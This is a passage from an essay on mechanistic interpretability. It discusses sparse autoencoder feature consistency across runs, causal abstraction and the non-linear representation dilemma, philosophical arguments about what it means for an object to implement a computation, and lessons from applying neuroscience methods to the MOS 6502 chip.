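The argument from nested mechanisms supports explanations at many levels, but it doesn't show that rival accounts at the same level are all acceptable. Biologists describe both organs and cells, but if two biologists disagreed about whether the heart pumps blood, one would be wrong.

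The dispute over GPT-J's arithmetic may be of this kind. If the Clock algorithm and the "bag of heuristics" predict different answers to unfamiliar sums, they can't both be right about those sums, even if both are useful on familiar ones. Intervention tests may not settle every such case. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but cites an argument that it isn't sufficient.

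Other rival decompositions describe the same activations in different units, and we can sometimes choose between them by comparing their description lengths. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that explanations of activations should be accurate and concise, and that rewarding only accuracy and sparsity favours extremely large dictionaries.

In the network that represents three colours and three shapes, for example, sparsity favoured nine latents for the combinations over six for the separate properties. But if all nine combinations are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, the same as identifying a colour and then a shape (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3). The larger dictionary therefore doesn't shorten the description of each picture, and it takes longer to write down because it has nine directions instead of six.

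This criterion still leaves some room for choice. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also proposes improving explanations by reducing description length, but it allows people to start from different assumptions about what is simple. It notes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human understanding.

If two accounts of a network translate exactly into each other and make the same predictions under every intervention, choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it is reasonable to accept both. If their predictions differ, both may be worth using while the evidence is incomplete, but they can't both be entirely right.

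## Do different methods and runs find the same units?

If a network has one right set of units, separate searches ought to find it. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin helped persuade sceptics that atoms exist by showing that very different experiments gave roughly the same number of molecules in a given amount of gas. Interpretability researchers can similarly run their searches many times and compare the results.

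Disagreement between methods or runs wouldn't prove that a network has no base units, because a search can miss them. Agreement can mislead too, since runs of one method may share a bias. In the extreme case of neurons, everyone who lists them gets the same list, but only because the network's designers fixed it before training, so their agreement is no evidence that neurons are the right units.

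### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder with more latents often has several narrower latents in place of a single broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In one case, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The smallest had 768 latents, and the number doubled with each successive autoencoder, up to 98,304.

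Their first technique, stitching, tests whether the smaller list is complete. They add a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructs the activations better, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and adding the latent duplicates it, so they replace the old counterparts with the new latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they treat a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder is below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two latents with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

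By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest autoencoder's error was 3.29 on text where that latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. This gap was twice as large as the gap for the larger of the two autoencoders. Error was still falling between the two largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

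So the small dictionaries are incomplete, but that alone doesn't count against the units they contain, just as finding only sixty chemical elements wouldn't count against those elements.

The second technique is a more direct challenge because it tests whether latents are divisible. A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the latents of another one to reconstruct each latent's direction from a few "meta-latents". Leask and colleagues used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 latents of a large autoencoder, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

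However, the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A list of general properties could fit other people too, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may be in the remaining 45%. Even if researchers can divide the Einstein direction into parts, the network may still use it as a whole. To show that the network uses the parts separately, they would have to find later layers that respond to the "scientist" part on its own.

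The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. This supports the idea that large autoencoders learn compounds of what small ones learn, but it doesn't make the meta-latents canonical, because the researchers also chose how many there would be.

The sparsity penalty explains why compounds appear. In the example of three colours and three shapes, it favoured nine latents, one for each combination, over six for the separate properties, although the nine pictures themselves give no reason to prefer either dictionary.

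Other data could distinguish the two dictionaries. For example, a plain blue patch has a colour but no shape. The smaller dictionary can describe it exactly with "blue" alone, but no combination of the nine latents can, because each of them adds as much shape as colour. If researchers put the activations for "blue" alone into the network and later layers still processed them as blue, that would be evidence for the smaller dictionary.

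Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They say that simply training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find such units, and that researchers should choose an autoencoder size to suit the task.

### A different training objective

Two of that study's researchers, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda, soon helped show that a change in training removes much of the problem. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder whose groups of latents nest like Russian dolls. The first group has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own. A larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary.

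Suppose the first group in the colour and shape example has room for six latents. Separate latents for colours and shapes do better there because they can reconstruct all nine pictures, while six latents for combinations would cover only six. Latents for combinations in later groups can't replace the separate ones, because the first group still has to reconstruct the pictures on its own.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using 65,536 latents in five nested groups. They looked particularly at "absorption", in which a general latent fails to respond to some cases it should cover. For instance, a latent for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name. In a test based on the first letters of words, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested autoencoder and 0.49 for an ordinary one. The nested autoencoder used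 one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one split the same information across three. But the nested one explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% instead of 72%.

They conclude that these faults are "artifacts of myopic training objectives". This is a good reply to anyone who takes splitting as proof that networks have no definite features. But the nested autoencoder's results depend on further choices, since researchers set the sizes of the groups and assume that general concepts should come first. In an artificial test, Bussmann and colleagues arranged known features in a hierarchy, and the nested autoencoder recovered them much better than the ordinary one. Nobody knows whether a language model's features are arranged that way. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same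 features in every run.

### The same search from a different start

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training begins. Changing only the seed is the simplest way to test whether a search finds the same units each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the data and its order the same. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that activate the latents and for the directions the latents write.

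Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45° apart, but that is far closer than chance would produce. Pythia 160M, a small research model, has activations with 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in such a space, the closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Pythia, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable latent won't necessarily appear in another run. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. Paulo and Belrose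 conclude that latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Later studies have found more agreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents for Pythia 160M. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were the same, but 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. However, the study used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Agreement also depended heavily on how often a latent was active. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

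Song and colleagues also show how runs can disagree about features that exist. They generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The autoencoders matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, several can be good matches for one feature, and different runs end up with different ones. When they gave autoencoders 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and the similarity between runs to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement on real models comes from using the wrong number of latents.

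Song and colleagues, however, argue that consistency is achievable, based on a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct activations perfectly. Two such dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if the data is varied enough, each dictionary uses at most a fixed number of latents per input, and no two different combinations of that many latents within a dictionary give the same activations. But real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

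### Stable latents and shared regions

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and only their seeds differed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

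Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run may have divided that region along different directions. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

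Something similar may happen with Llama's number circles, because a circle lies in a plane and has no natural starting point for dividing it up. In such cases the plane is a better candidate for a unit than any direction within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that all unstable latents arise this way. More training doesn't get rid of unstable latents, since their share levelled off at about 8%.

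Agreement between runs isn't automatic. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well. So the stability in the trained model reflects something that GPT-2 learned.

Stable latents can still be the wrong units. Older autoencoders, which penalise the total strength of the latents, had only 0.3% unstable latents at a similar level of sparsity, but they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. In the colour and shape example, every run might find the same nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

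In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) also tried to increase agreement between runs. They extended the nested design by giving every latent its own place in a strict order. On artificial data, this gave an average similarity to the true features of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder. On Gemma-2 2B, runs agreed more on the first thousand or so latents than runs of nested autoencoders did, but less over the whole dictionary.

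### Atomic at a chosen level of detail

One response is to define good units by what explanations need. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concepts missing and no latents unused. Only a few latents should be active at once, so that people can follow the explanation.

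The criteria require the set of concepts to be "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity", so a unit is atomic only because the chosen explanation doesn't divide it further. Such units are relatively fundamental. The six latents for colours and shapes meet the criteria if those are the concepts we want, and the nine combinations meet them if we want coloured shapes. The criteria don't require different runs to find the same units.

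Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and found that descriptions were slightly less predictive for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation. They gave a language model a description of a latent and asked it to rank three examples by how strongly they would activate it. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for that quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The small difference persisted when they changed the models that wrote and judged the descriptions.

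They also found latents that seem to have the same function for different inputs. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The two latents were almost never active together, but adding either one's direction to the activations had nearly the same effect on the model's next word. The directions they write have a similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for the directions that activate them.

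Whether these two latents count as the same unit therefore depends on which directions we compare. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that latents write, while Paulo and Belrose required a match on both the read and write directions. This difference, along with the sizes of their dictionaries, may partly explain why their estimates of agreement differ.

### How many explanations fit one behaviour?

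Even if everyone agreed on the units, they might not agree on what the units do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

| Inputs A, B | A or B | Not both | First method: both of these | A without B | B without A | Second method: either of these |
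|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit in the network without the rest of the network, and found 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they looked for logical steps that its neurons could be carrying out, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

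They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from the two methods in the table and searching for groups of neurons where an intervention had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the method. Both methods matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them to its neurons.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when its inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if we raise the cutoff to 1.5.

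As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

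Some of these explanations conflict less than one might expect from the totals. The neuron in the example adds its inputs, so both interpretations of it are correct but incomplete. A circuit that works on its own is sufficient for the behaviour, but the complete network may not rely on that circuit alone. XOR also constrains explanations unusually little, because it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several such tasks, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. Explanations of a language model have to fit far more behaviour, which might rule out more of them. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

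They conclude that the field's current tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers could accept this and ask only that explanations be useful for prediction and control. Or they could adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

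### What would settle the question

Most of these comparisons are between sparse autoencoders, which share many assumptions. Agreement between methods with different biases would be much stronger evidence. Suppose several kinds of autoencoder and a parameter decomposition, each run from many seeds, all traced a model's answers to the same parts. If those parts also accounted for nearly all of the model's performance and could be used to predict the effects of new interventions, these results would be hard to explain unless the model really had those parts.

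The methods would first have to recover the units of networks whose design is known, and find no such agreement in networks with random weights. These checks are just as important for concluding that there is no single right set of units. If methods that passed them kept finding different units in the same trained model, and each set predicted new interventions equally well, that would be good evidence for this conclusion. If the methods haven't passed, their disagreement may only show that they don't work well enough.

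The results for GPT-2 suggest that the answer could be mixed, with some latents that nearly every run finds and some regions that recur even though the individual latents within them do not. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same across runs, even if it is at a higher level than the units the search began with. A network's definite units could then be single directions in some places and whole planes in others, and a method that lists only single directions would miss the planes.

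## What limits the choice of a higher-level description?

If an explanation can stop above the lowest level, we need a way to rule out bad higher-level descriptions. Researchers match a high-level description to a network by translating the network's activations into the description's terms. If any translation were allowed, they might be able to match every description to every network, and a match would then be no evidence of how the network works.

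### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had met this problem by 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, even a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in order to reply to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* For example, a machine might alternate between two states, A and B. If we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, we can divide the time into seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so we can use "A" for all the states it passes through in the odd minutes and "B" for those in the even minutes. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine would.

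John Searle made a similar claim in a 1990 address. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), he says that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels only record what happened. A real A-B machine goes to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. Chalmers therefore requires the labels to also cover states that the machine could have been in but wasn't.

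This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting starts a separate series of states, so the rock has enough reliable sequences to match every state of any machine that takes no input. Machines with inputs are harder to match, but a system that also records its inputs can do it. Each of its states then corresponds to one history of inputs, and we can label that state with whatever state the machine would have reached after the same inputs. A device that records its inputs and always outputs 0 would therefore count as one that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the answer.

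The states of most interesting computations have several components that can vary independently. Chalmers's solution is to require each component to correspond to a separate region of the object, so the labels for one region can't depend on what is in another. A fake is still possible if every region records the contents of all the others, but with three regions such a system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

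Searle accepts that, under a stricter definition of computation, a wall would probably not count as running WordStar. But he thinks such a definition doesn't address his main point, that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns symbols to physical states. Chalmers agrees that observers can choose among several true descriptions of a system, but not that they decide which descriptions are true. This seems right, because an engineer can decide that a high voltage stands for 1, but that choice doesn't change what happens to the output when the voltage drops.

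### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction applies the same idea to neural networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The method has four steps:

- Write down a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. For instance, the model might first compute S = x + y and then output S + z.
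- Propose an alignment, meaning a place in the network that is supposed to hold S.
- Run the network on one input, but replace the activations at that place with those from a run on another input. This is an interchange intervention.
- Make the same swap in the high-level model and check whether the two outputs agree.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which they do agree.

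In a network small enough to check by hand, neuron 1 computes x + y, neuron 2 copies z, and the output is the two neurons' sum. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and copy in activations from a run on 4, 5, 7.

| Neurons copied | Network's output | Prediction if they hold x + y | Prediction if they hold y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 12 | 13 |
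| Both | 9 + 7 = 16 | 12 | 13 |

The variable x + y passes at neuron 1 and would pass for every other pair of inputs, so its accuracy is 100%. The variable y + z fails at every neuron. If the inputs are single digits, its best possible accuracy is 10%, because copying neuron 2 gives the predicted answer only when the two inputs have the same y.

A single swap can mislead, because different descriptions of a neuron can predict the same result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 as their example, and copying neuron 1 from the second run into the first gives 12. But if neuron 1 stored y + z, the result would also be 12, because each number in the second input is exactly 3 higher than its counterpart in the first. Researchers therefore need to test many different pairs of inputs.

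In most trained networks, the neurons that encode one variable also encode others. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They replace the values of some of those coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate measures the activations along one direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that determines whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. Researchers couldn't find a variable for "the first pair match" in any set of neurons, but they found it after a rotation.

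The results for larger networks are less clear than for the tiny one. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used rotations to look for intermediate sums. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, x + y scored better than y + z or x + z, probably because the model reads from left to right, but none of the three was fully accurate. The model seems to be in different states for different inputs.

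The total, x + y + z, scored 100% in every layer, but this doesn't show the steps towards the answer, because the total already contains the whole answer. Pîslar and colleagues point out that a bolder hypothesis has more chances to be wrong, so an accuracy score means little without some measure of how bold the hypothesis is.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers can use any reversible map within each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

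- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs always produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are mild. For example, they prove that language models of the usual design almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if we ignore rounding.

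The theorem works for much the same reason as Chalmers's recording device. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, itself compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce activations that lead to the required output. Chalmers had blocked this by giving each component its own region, but researchers gave up that protection when they allowed variables to spread over shared neurons.

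The two-neuron network fails the second condition, because 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same activations. Now add a third neuron that copies y but has no effect on the output. The layer then identifies its input, and y + z can pass. We use these coordinates:

- p = neuron 2 + neuron 3, which equals y + z
- q = neuron 1 − neuron 3, which equals x
- r = neuron 3, which equals y

In the run on 1, 2, 3, we replace p = 5 with the 12 from the run on 4, 5, 7. Converting back gives neuron 3 = 2, neuron 2 = 12 − 2 = 10 and neuron 1 = 1 + 2 = 3. The output is 3 + 10 = 13, as it would be if the network added y and z first, and the same holds for every pair of inputs. But the network still adds x and y first, because we only added a neuron that it doesn't use.

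Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. With rotations, the two intermediate judgements in the task with two pairs of objects had seemed easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the third. With more powerful maps, this difference disappeared and the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights scored over 80%.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a powerful map, models with random weights scored 100%, although they can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they fail its last condition.

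Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for.

### Possible restrictions

The choice is usually restricted to linear maps. The best reason for this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use whatever a weighted sum can recover. Networks whose algorithms are known also provide some evidence for the restriction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes 600 networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count duplicates. Comparing the networks' activations through linear maps alone was enough to tell these two groups apart.

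But linear maps can miss information that a network stores. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that were trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, and a linear map can't separate them.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, as the one that made y + z pass did. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls such results parasitic, because the map links causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a linear map made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations gives some protection. For example, no rotation would make y + z pass in the three-neuron network. However, rotations fail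 to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need a more flexible map.

If we delete the third neuron, the network adds as well as before, but no map of any kind can find y + z. The network therefore did not rely on y + z to get its sums right.

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones, because a simple map is less able to carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Interpretability researchers had a similar argument some years earlier about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes and measures of complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled how to weigh accuracy against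 complexity.

The trade-off between a map's simplicity and its score is informative even without a rule for weighing one against the other. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

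A stricter requirement is that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a powerful map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its score was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new kinds of input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is bizarre, since the map still gives perfect control over the outputs. But they argue that this doesn't always explain much, because people rarely want to understand only a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike in the same way. If we think the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A map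 that matches the algorithm only on shapes and faces gives no grounds for that prediction. They cite work in which locating variables with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Researchers can also require an account to predict the results of interventions that nobody used to build it. Joshi and colleagues explain why the range of interventions matters. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts researchers use, their results can't show whether a model represents the two separately. Evidence from a set of interventions supports every explanation that agrees on their results, so a stronger claim needs new interventions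 or an explicit assumption.

Showing that a part affects the output doesn't establish what the part does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused problems that later went away. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions. Similarly, in language models, later components can partly compensate for ones that researchers remove. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. A wrong description is less likely to pass this test than to score well on the final output, because most alignment maps are trained on the output alone.

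### Where the restrictions come from

The formal theory can't supply the restrictions. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, an abstraction that holds for a system can be carried over to any reversible redescription of it, as long as we translate the interventions too. In the three-neuron network, changing p while leaving q and r alone amounts to a change to neuron 2. Changing r alone is also simple in the new coordinates, but it alters all three neurons. The theory applies equally to both sets of coordinates, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside it.

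Some limits on the choice come from the network. Its later layers take weighted sums, some of its neurons have no effect on the output, and its design determines which parts can influence which. Other limits come from the researcher, who decides what behaviour to explain, which new inputs matter and how much error to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks, and they relate these restrictions to the aims of the explanation. The closure and natural latent tests for higher levels also require someone to choose the variables.

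However, the restrictions we choose don't fully determine the result. With linear maps, the same algorithm fits a trained Pythia model much better than the same model with random weights. The researchers and their standards are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the network. This is strong evidence against the view that higher-level descriptions are purely a matter of choice. But the results also change if we keep the network and change the class of maps, so the evidence doesn't support a single list of levels that holds for every purpose.

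The inquirer's purpose can also make one restriction better than another, so the choice is not entirely arbitrary. Someone who only wants to control the three-neuron network's output can always rely on y + z. But y + z would mislead someone who wants to know which neurons they can safely delete, so that person has a good reason to insist on x + y.

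## What each level of description leaves out

Even a good higher-level description omits something, and so, in a different way, does a complete record of the lowest level. The dispute over where explanation should end therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether complete knowledge of the lowest level gives understanding. If it did, the weights would be enough, and nobody would need features or circuits. The second is whether a higher-level account loses anything that matters, since nobody would need to go back to the weights if it didn't.

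### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. It ran the Apple I in the 1970s, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of the chip.

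A good explanation of how a processor works is already known. The processor reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers. It decodes the instruction, which switches on the right parts of the chip, and an arithmetic unit does the sum. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 200 each stopped two. A further 186 each stopped just one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need while starting up and the others don't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

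The other analyses produced both real findings and false leads. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, although none of those examined was directly involved in setting it. A statistical test of influence correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of these analyses revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions.

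### Was it a fair test?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many backup circuits, and they change as they learn. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, which Sejnowski says is not true of a brain. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's code, so damaging the chip was unlikely to show how the game works. A trained network is more like a brain in this respect, because its weights hold what it has learned. Researchers who zeroed 28 neurons in Llama therefore learned something specific to addition.

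Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that Jonas and Kording hardly studied behaviour, since they recorded ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. Krakauer and colleagues don't think a full recording and better algorithms would have helped, because there would still have been no hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

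Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark because the sound reaches one ear slightly before the other. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this. Signals from the two ears pass through delays of different lengths to a row of detectors. Each detector responds only if both signals arrive together, so the one that responds indicates the sound's direction. Researchers later looked for such delays and detectors in the owl's brain and largely confirmed the proposal. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

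A more technical objection is also that removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose a machine scores 100 if either of two parts works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. If we remove both, in either order, the second removal causes the whole loss of 100. Averaged over the two orders, each part gets credit for 50. Economists call this average the Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied it to a tiny network that plays *Space Invaders*. Removing one neuron with all 11 of its connections barely affected the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. By Shapley value, the same neuron was the most important in the network.

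Better experiments can correct some of the mistakes that single lesions produce, but they still yield a ranking of parts. No one could learn from a ranking of transistors that the chip contains adders.

Jonas and Kording agree that a different approach might have worked. They suggest making the chip repeat a single operation, so that a lesion would affect only that operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known about them. The chip divides neatly into working parts, each a group of transistors. *Getting over Atomism* argues more generally that a system's complexity doesn't show that decomposing it will fail, since parts whose roles depend on their context are still parts.

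Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation of the processor, including every adder, but knowing all the transistors did not let them understand it. They lacked a way to tell which transistors worked together and what each group did.

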